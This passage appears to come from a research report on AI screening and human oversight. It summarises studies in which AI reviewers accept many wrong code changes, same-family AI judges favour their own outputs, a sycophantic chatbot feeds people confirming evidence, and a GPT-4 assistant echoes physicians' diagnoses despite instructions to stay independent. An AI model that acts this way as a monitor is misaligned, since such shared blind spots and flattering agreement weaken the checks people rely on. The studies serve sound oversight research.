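An AI screener has more evidence when it reviews code, because it can run the program. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to the web framework Django. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

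Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort setting. More effort reduced the share of wrong changes accepted, from 67% at low effort to 45% at high effort for Opus 5.5, which rejected 6% of the correct changes at both settings. For Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, the share of wrong changes accepted fell from 78% to 51%, though at medium effort it rejected 20% of the correct changes. If 16.7% of incoming changes were wrong, 8.8% of those Opus 5.5 accepted at high effort would be wrong.

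These figures may overstate the models' errors. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable. An AI coder made that assessment, and no person has redone it. Familiarity with the official fix may mislead a screener. Opus 5.5 accepted 71% of wrong changes in reviews where it appeared to rely on its memory of the fix, compared with 46% in the other reviews. However, it may rely on memory more often in harder cases, which could also explain the difference.

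Some errors are hard to catch without reading another document. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and tested 12 AI reviewing systems. In the astrophysics papers, the hardest errors to catch were citations that misreported another paper. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors. No other system caught more than 26.7%. In the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature already, the best systems caught about 60% without being required to retrieve the cited papers.

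Running code helped Claude Opus 4.7 catch numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. With the same instructions, it caught 79% of them when it could only read the paper and 91% when it also had a set of tools. The choice of model mattered more, as three leading models given identical prompts differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Most systems had false positive rates below 10% on papers without planted errors.

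A screener may also miss errors because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 language models check answers to nine sets of problems. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where testing a solution is easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because a model usually needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it.

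### Sound answers that the screener rejects

A screener that catches many errors can still be a poor one. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Three reviewers each accepted or rejected the same 100 answers without seeing the solution key. When a reviewer rejected an answer, Flash-Lite received the reviewer's criticism and had one chance to revise. The reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b (a mid-range model from another family), and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

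| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (itself) | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

When Gemini reviewed its own work, it had the highest catch rate but no statistically significant gain in accuracy. It rejected 59 answers, 18 of which were correct, so 69% of its rejections were justified. For gpt-oss-20b, 27 of 28 rejections (96%) were justified. Llama accepted almost everything and changed no final answers, but doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

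The false rejections in self-review were mostly harmless because Gemini usually repeated its correct answer. It did so after 15 of the 18 false rejections and switched to a wrong answer after the other three. If all 18 answers had become wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% without any review.

The comparison changes if the screen discards rejected answers instead of sending them back. Self-review would then pass 41 answers, 7 of them wrong (17%), while gpt-oss-20b would pass 72, 21 of them wrong (29%). Self-review would let through a smaller share of wrong answers, but it would discard 18 correct ones, compared with one for gpt-oss-20b.

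Tanveer found that the choice of reviewer clearly affected which answers were rejected, but its effect on how well the first model repaired them was less certain. Gemini's changed answers were right 26% of the time after its own criticism and 50% of the time after criticism from gpt-oss-20b, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers differed in both model family and ability, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as approvals. These made up 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b, which probably lowered both of its rejection rates.

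### Errors shared within a model family

Companies often release families of models with a common design and overlapping training data, such as the different sizes of Llama 3. A screener from the same family as the model that wrote an output may have the same gaps in knowledge and accept the same bad arguments.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model that graded others against its own answers marked shared mistakes as correct, so it tended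 to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own company.

Lu and colleagues studied the case closest to screening, in which one model checks another's complete solution. They measured *verifier gain*, which is how much checking reduces the share of wrong answers among those that pass. The gain was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked work from another model family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own solutions. Training models to reason better made them better at checking other families' work, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. The study used open models available in 2025, so the size of these effects may differ in current systems.

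Gemini's self-review in Tanveer's experiment does not fit this pattern neatly. Gemini judged its own answers harshly, whether they were right or wrong. Self-review still improved accuracy less than the outside reviewer did, but this was because Gemini rejected correct answers, not because it missed errors.

Part of the family effect may be a preference for familiar text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers they had not written themselves. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. Controls for quality, including human ratings, did not remove the difference. Text from their own family was also easier for the judges to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*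 (2026) reports a similar bias in medicine, where all eight models tested ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. A scoring guide did not eliminate this bias.

However, choosing a screener from a different model family does not guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method of reading the verdicts, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others.

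These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that none of the models had written, so their test could not detect a screener's preference for a familiar style or line of reasoning. Operators should consider a screener's accuracy on the author's actual outputs first. If several screeners are about equally accurate, it is sensible to choose one from a different model family than the author.

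Adding more AI screeners offers limited protection because their errors overlap (the arithmetic is in the previous section). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Even a different kind of screener may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given more time to reason and warned about the likely causes.

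## What does a flawed AI output do to the person who sees it?

People who see a wrong AI answer often judge worse than people who see no AI answer. An *exposure effect* is a change in someone's judgement caused by seeing a flawed output. It makes a false pass more harmful, because the final judge may no longer be able to reach the right answer on their own. It also matters for screens that mark problems, since the judge still reads the flawed output.

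In the anticoagulant example, the doctor may start from the AI's excessive dose and adjust it too little (anchoring), look mainly for results that support it (confirmation bias), or trust it over a visible kidney test result (automation bias). After a pharmacist corrects the dose, the draft may still influence how the doctor sees the case (continued influence). These mechanisms overlap, and most experiments measure their combined harm.

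### Anchoring, and whether answering first helps

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. An obvious remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians diagnosed patients from written cases with help from a customised GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians read the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered alone, using ordinary reference works, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them.

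The second group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who read the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who read the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

Answering first brought no benefit in this trial, but the AI scored 87% on its own, and anchoring on a good answer does little harm. The trial did not separate out the cases where the AI was wrong. Its closest measure is how physicians' scores changed when they answered first and then consulted the AI. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

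The AI's answers also moved towards the physicians'. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% when it had not. This happened even though the AI's instructions were to analyse each case independently. An operator who wants an independent second opinion should keep the decision-maker's first answer out of the AI's input.

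### Confirmation bias in the search that follows

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and overweight information that supports an existing belief. Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* examine how this bias affects people who oversee an AI. In both, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked participants for their own answer, with a probability, before any contact with the model. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

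In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned the model in a chat, and then answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. This resembles a single round of debate, a method covered in a later section.

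Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by copying the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments made people defer less. The odds that participants gave to the model's answer typically rose fivefold without the arguments and threefold with them. People who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, partly because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

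Participants overcame the model's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

Study 2 gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought that only about 40% of the points would be useful for a non-expert to investigate.

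Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but usually not enough to change their minds. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. If an argument has five true steps and one false one, most spot checks will miss the false step.

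The experiment cannot fully separate this bias from the difficulty of the questions, because an unbiased search might also have turned up misleading support. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may pull both weak and strong researchers towards the AI's own accuracy, but this is only a possibility, because the comparison group was small and not randomly assigned.

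A judge who uses a chatbot for the follow-up search may make the problem worse. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot and one instructed to provide confirming evidence both made people more confident and less likely to find the rule, to a similar degree. Random sequences that fitted the rule worked better because some contradicted what people expected.

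### Automation bias among clinicians

In an early study of this harm in medicine, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 457 US hospital clinicians in 2022 and early 2023. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure, sometimes with predictions from a model that read chest X-rays. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

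A biased prediction thus lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary prediction raised it. At those rates, using the predictions would lower a hospital's overall accuracy if more than about one in five were biased.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Some of the heatmaps should have revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. With heatmaps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than without them.

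Expertise partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the gaps overstate the harm done by the wrong ones.

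*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. This is worrying because the person making the final decision often knows less than the screener.

Later studies found similar harm from language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group did significantly worse. The course did not prevent the harm, but without an untrained group for comparison, the trial could not show whether the course reduced it.

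Written explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

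Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give little support for this. Radiologists repeated the AI's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw the diagnosis alone. The AI's answers were also right more often with step-by-step reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI's answer was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

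Radiologists did worst with the ranked list. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. This may be surprising, because doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. Each format produced only a few wrong diagnoses, and not always on the same cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

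A person who is unsure about a final decision can often ask a colleague, order a test or leave the decision open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people hold off in this way. In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it would not be a sensible shortcut.

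In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. When the experiment was repeated, the rates were 44% and 3%.

People with access to AI attempted more questions, but the extra answers were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake had an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

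Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, but took away nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded people of these terms at every question.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
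| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and improved their accuracy, but most of the harm from having AI available remained. Given these results, a typical participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI available and about 3 cents without it.

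Participants in these conditions chose whether to ask for advice, whereas a final judge usually receives the AI's output automatically. The last experiment therefore showed the advice to everyone in the AI groups. The results were similar. Without stakes, people declined to answer 1% of the time and were right 7% of the time; with stakes, those figures rose to 7% and 14%.

Marcoccia and colleagues used film trivia, small sums and an AI that was almost always wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, as it would be with good screening. Such an AI would do less harm on average, but people might doubt its rare errors even less.

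Incentives had less effect in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. In Study 1, telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference. In the second wave of Study 2, participants earned $15 for each correct answer and still became more confident in wrong answers after their research. Extra effort may have helped less here because a person who does not know surgery or Lojban has little to rely on besides the AI, whereas someone unsure about a film can ignore the AI or decline to answer.

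The added confidence can also last. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Their confidence stayed higher after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback on their performance only partly corrected it.

### Influence that survives a warning or correction

Psychologists use the term *continued influence effect* for people's tendency to keep relying on information after a clear correction. This effect matters most for screens that attach a warning to a flawed output.

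General disclaimers appear to do little. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. Some read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They agreed more with its claims than people who read an unrelated article, whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT. Adding ChatGPT's usual notice that it can make mistakes had no significant effect. A longer passage beforehand, explaining why AI text can be biased or false, lowered trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's content did reduce its influence, and the passage and correction together removed it.

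A warning about a specific item can work better than a disclaimer, but the item can still influence people considerably. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the average rating was −0.29 when noise covered the confession and 2.14 when people saw the deepfake without a warning. It was 0.62 when people were first warned that this particular video had been identified as a deepfake, so the warning removed just over 60% of the video's influence. Even people who said they believed the warning were influenced by the video.

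The participants may have reasoned better than the results suggest. The official and the bribe were fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were asked to judge. A doctor deciding on a real prescription has more reason to disregard a draft they know is wrong.

Warnings also reduced trust in genuine material. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for a real recording of the same confession from 2.18 to 1.49. A screen that puts a general warning on every output could likewise make judges doubt sound ones.

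These experiments suggest that a marking screen works better when its note states the specific error and gives the correct information, like the pharmacist's note with a lower dose. Neither experiment tested such notes on professionals at work. Hiding the output keeps the person from seeing the error at all. The next section describes an experiment with 259 clinicians that tested this approach.

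## What happens when suspect outputs are hidden from the final judge?

Selective prediction hides an AI's predictions where they are unlikely to help. It is an obvious remedy for the harm that wrong predictions cause, and the idea dates back to 1970 research on classifiers that may decline to answer.

Developers usually evaluate this method by simulation. They collect people's answers without AI and the AI's answers to the same cases, then calculate how the two would perform together. Where the system would withhold the AI's prediction, they use the person's answer. This assumes that people who know a prediction has been withheld decide as they would without AI. Experiments suggest that this knowledge changes people's decisions, and that the change can help or harm.

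### A study of 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on hospital clinicians in nine US states. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The simulated patients, based on real records, had respiratory failure with the same three possible causes as in the team's 2023 study: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these or none, so each required separate decisions on antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100.

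All the clinicians first treated three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly divided the clinicians into two groups for six more patients. One group, with 125 clinicians, saw all the AI's scores. The other, with 134, saw the same scores, except that the words "the model defers to you" replaced any score the screen withheld. Three of the six patients had at least one withheld score.

The screen was close to ideal because the researchers built it from the known diagnoses. It withheld 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and only about 11% of those 28 were correct. The paper describes the screen as withholding every wrong prediction, but it also reports 91% accuracy for the remaining 107, so a few wrong ones apparently stayed visible. A real screen would make many more mistakes, but this one let the researchers study how people react to withholding when the screen is almost always right.

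The table covers only the conditions for which the screen would withhold the prediction. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the clinicians' results without AI.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
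| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| False diagnoses (false positives) | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |

As expected, wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy, by 12 percentage points compared with no AI. When those predictions were withheld, accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, a gap that could be due to chance. The 5-point difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared each group only with the results without AI.

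Withholding predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI, and they missed just as many when they saw the wrong predictions. This matters because, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, leaving a patient with respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily.

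The results for diagnosis are more favourable. Withholding almost completely restored diagnostic accuracy, the registered primary outcome. Clinicians missed more diagnoses than they did without AI, but not significantly more. The evidence that withholding causes missed treatments is therefore weaker than if the primary outcome had shown the same effect, although both sets of results point in the same direction.

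Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison. Tiredness alone is an unlikely explanation, because clinicians missed no more treatments on the predictions that stayed visible. On those, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the group with the screen.

Most predictions belong to this second set, so the screen still looks worthwhile overall. Weighting the two sets by size (28 and 107) gives a treatment accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with the screen.

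### Differences between clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues also compared physicians with physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter. They called these comparisons exploratory and ran no significance tests because the groups were too small.

Wrong predictions hurt clinicians with less training more than they hurt physicians. The less-trained clinicians' treatment accuracy fell from 66% to 48%, then recovered to 61% when the screen withheld the predictions. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 52% and recovered only to 54%. Missed treatments rose by about 10 percentage points in both groups when predictions were withheld, so longer training did not appear to protect against this error.

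Prior experience with such tools might affect how clinicians respond to withheld predictions. Among the 181 clinicians the researchers classed as new to AI, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when suspect predictions were withheld. Among the 78 classed as experienced, they rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy recovered fully. Experienced users may have learned not to read much into a missing prediction. However, they were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, and any of these differences might explain the result. The survey question about experience also asked whether clinicians had used "a clinical decision support tool", which could include a simple drug alert.

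### Why a withheld prediction can act as a signal

Clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the AI had found no sign of the disease. The researchers tried to prevent this: clinicians in the group with the screen could continue only after selecting a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Because the survey required this answer, it does not prove that clinicians understood the statement or remembered it when treating a patient.

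The missed treatments fit this explanation well. When a patient had the disease and the AI was wrong, clinicians missed 41% of treatments if they saw the AI's score, which indicated that the disease was unlikely, and 42% if they saw the deferral message instead. A message meant to be neutral had about the same effect as wrong advice not to treat. The unnecessary treatments fit less well. If clinicians took the message as a "no", they should have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but the rate was 41% with the message and 40% without AI. False diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

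Jabbour and colleagues also suggest *availability bias*, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and think less about pneumonia, even though the patient could have both. If so, the problem would be the contrast between visible and missing scores. An experiment could test this by hiding all three scores whenever the screen withholds one. The 28 withheld predictions belonged to 23 patients, so making this a permanent policy would mean losing those patients' other 41 predictions, most of which were correct.

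Deferral may also make a case seem harder. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the affected cases 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with some withheld. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test whether they were due to chance, but doubt could make a clinician hesitate to start a treatment.

### An experiment in which deferral helped

An earlier experiment found that people were more accurate when told that an AI system had deferred a decision to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal because wind or heat set off the camera. An AI system scored each photograph from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal). Photographs with scores between two thresholds went to a person, and the AI's answer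 was accepted for the rest.

The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest expected accuracy for a given amount of human work. At the setting they used, people would review about 1% of photographs, reducing a month's work from about 302 hours to 3.

In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 photographs that the system had deferred. Each photograph came with no message, the AI's prediction, a statement that the AI had deferred, or both the statement and the prediction. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

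People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred, a statistically significant difference. Bondi and colleagues think people took the message as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long anyone spent looking.

Showing the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy, even though the prediction was right as often as it was wrong. Compared with no message, a correct prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, because people and the AI found the same photographs difficult. Without any message, people already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could change few answers. They agreed with it on only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more. People were also more likely to follow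 the AI when they were unsure. Withholding predictions on hard cases therefore protects people where they are most easily misled.

Several differences could explain why the same kind of message helped here but led clinicians to miss treatments. Each photograph involved only one question, so no visible answers appeared beside a withheld one. Looking harder at a photograph can reveal a distant animal, but a clinician who has already read the whole record may gain little from rereading it. The reported benefit is also in overall accuracy, which can rise even if people miss more animals, as long as they raise fewer false alarms.

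Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would hold for other data, tasks or levels of expertise. When two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, the deferral message helped both, but the effects of the other messages varied.

### Deciding what to show by its value to the judge

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, decide whether to show a prediction based on how showing it changes the judge's own error rate, rather than on how likely the prediction is to be wrong. They do this because a wrong prediction does little harm if the judge would reject it, and a correct one helps little if the judge already knows the answer.

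For a case *x*, let r₀(x) be the probability that a person decides wrongly without the AI's information and r₁(x) the probability that they decide wrongly with it. The *value of information* is the difference:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

If 30% of people misjudge an email on their own and 20% do so after seeing the AI's verdict, showing the verdict reduces the error rate by 10 percentage points. If the figures are 10% and 25%, showing it raises the error rate by 15 points, so the screen should withhold it.

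Information can also be expensive, as when it comes from an invasive medical test. If the operator can afford to show information in only a share *B* of cases, the best policy is to choose the cases with the highest values and never show anything with a negative value. Formally, the screen shows the information when

VoI(x) ≥ max(0, q)

where *q* is the cut-off that the top share *B* of cases exceed. In many screened pipelines the AI has already produced its output and showing it costs almost nothing. There is then no limit to enforce, and the rule becomes simply to show whatever is expected to help.

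Nobody can directly observe the value of showing the information, because the same person cannot judge a case for the first time both with and without it. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate this value by giving the same cases to different people under the two conditions, then training a model to predict the errors in each. If the estimates are poor, the policy can do worse than showing nothing, but it raises the judge's error rate by at most *e*√*B*, where *e* is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimates and *B* is the share of cases in which the policy shows the information. If *e* is 10 percentage points and the policy shows the information in a quarter of cases, the error rate rises by at most 5 points.

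The researchers first tested the rule by simulation, using answers that people had already given. When spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time on their own and 76% when they always saw the AI's verdict. The rule reached about 81% by showing the verdict on up to 30% of emails. A simpler rule that showed it on the most difficult emails never did better than showing no verdicts, because the AI does not necessarily help with difficult cases. In the other task, identifying objects in blurred images, the AI's suggestions usually helped. Accuracy was about 77% without them, 85% with all of them and 86% at best under the rule.

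Two user studies then tested the policy with 545 people in total. Each person classified 20 emails or images. For some, the policy determined when the AI's suggestion appeared, while others could request it, up to a limit. On images, people were right 80% of the time under the policy and 77% when they requested suggestions themselves, a significant difference. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

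People followed the AI's verdict on an email 96% of the time when they had requested it, but 85% of the time when the policy supplied it. If they had always followed the verdicts the policy showed them, they would have been right on 85% of emails. The AI was right in most of these cases, so following it more often would have made people more accurate.

These studies do not show that withholding some suggestions works better than showing all of them, since no group saw every suggestion. They also do not show that, in the image task, the policy was better than people at choosing when to give help. People who could ask for help used it sparingly, perhaps because the researchers had said that ties for a bonus would go to whoever made fewer requests. When the limit was 14 images, people asked for help about 6 times on average, while the policy gave it on all 14, so the policy's advantage may have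 come from providing more help.

### The value rule needs the right baseline

The value rule also relies on the assumption behind the older simulations. Giacchetta and colleagues estimated r₀ from people who worked without AI. In the user studies, however, when the policy withheld a suggestion, people saw a message saying the AI had determined that "assistance is not required". The theory assumes that a decision depends only on the information disclosed in that case, but this message also gives people information.

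On the affected predictions, the clinicians made the wrong treatment decision 38% of the time without AI, 50% with the prediction shown and 45% with it withheld. A simulation that assumed withholding a prediction was the same as having no AI would estimate that the screen prevents 12 errors per 100 decisions (50 − 38), but the observed benefit was 5 (50 − 45). Suppose showing another prediction would raise the error rate from 38% to 41%. The value rule would withhold it, but if withholding it raises the rate to 45%, the clinician would do better seeing it. The gap between 38% and 45% could be due to chance, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

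Replacing r₀ with the error rate of people who see the message the screen will actually display would fix this problem. The rule can also weight some errors more heavily than others, although Giacchetta and colleagues weighted them all equally in their experiments. A hospital that gave missed treatments more weight would have less reason to withhold predictions from the clinicians in this study.

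### Should the judge know that something is missing?

The study of Serengeti photographs is the only one here that directly compares telling people an output has been hidden with not telling them, and its results favour telling them. The study of clinicians had no group whose scores were hidden without a message, so its results do not separate the effect of the missing score from the effect of the message.

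Hiding a suspect score without saying so is hard to recommend in medicine, because a clinician who normally sees three scores will notice when one is missing and may guess why.

Any message about a hidden output should give the true reason for hiding it. "The model defers to you" leaves the reason open, while "assistance is not required" suggests that the case is easy. This could mislead people, because the value rule also withholds information on difficult cases where the AI would make their answers worse. None of these experiments compared wordings, so the best one is unknown.

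Withholding can also change how people treat the advice they see later. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. In one group, the adviser commented on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. This second group had been told that the adviser would give advice only when its input was judged to be beneficial. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

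Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those whose adviser had sometimes held back accepted 53% of this later advice, compared with 38% for those who had received advice every time. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident group also found the task less mentally demanding when the adviser sometimes held back. Constant advice seems to have worn these people down, since they accepted less of it as the session went on.

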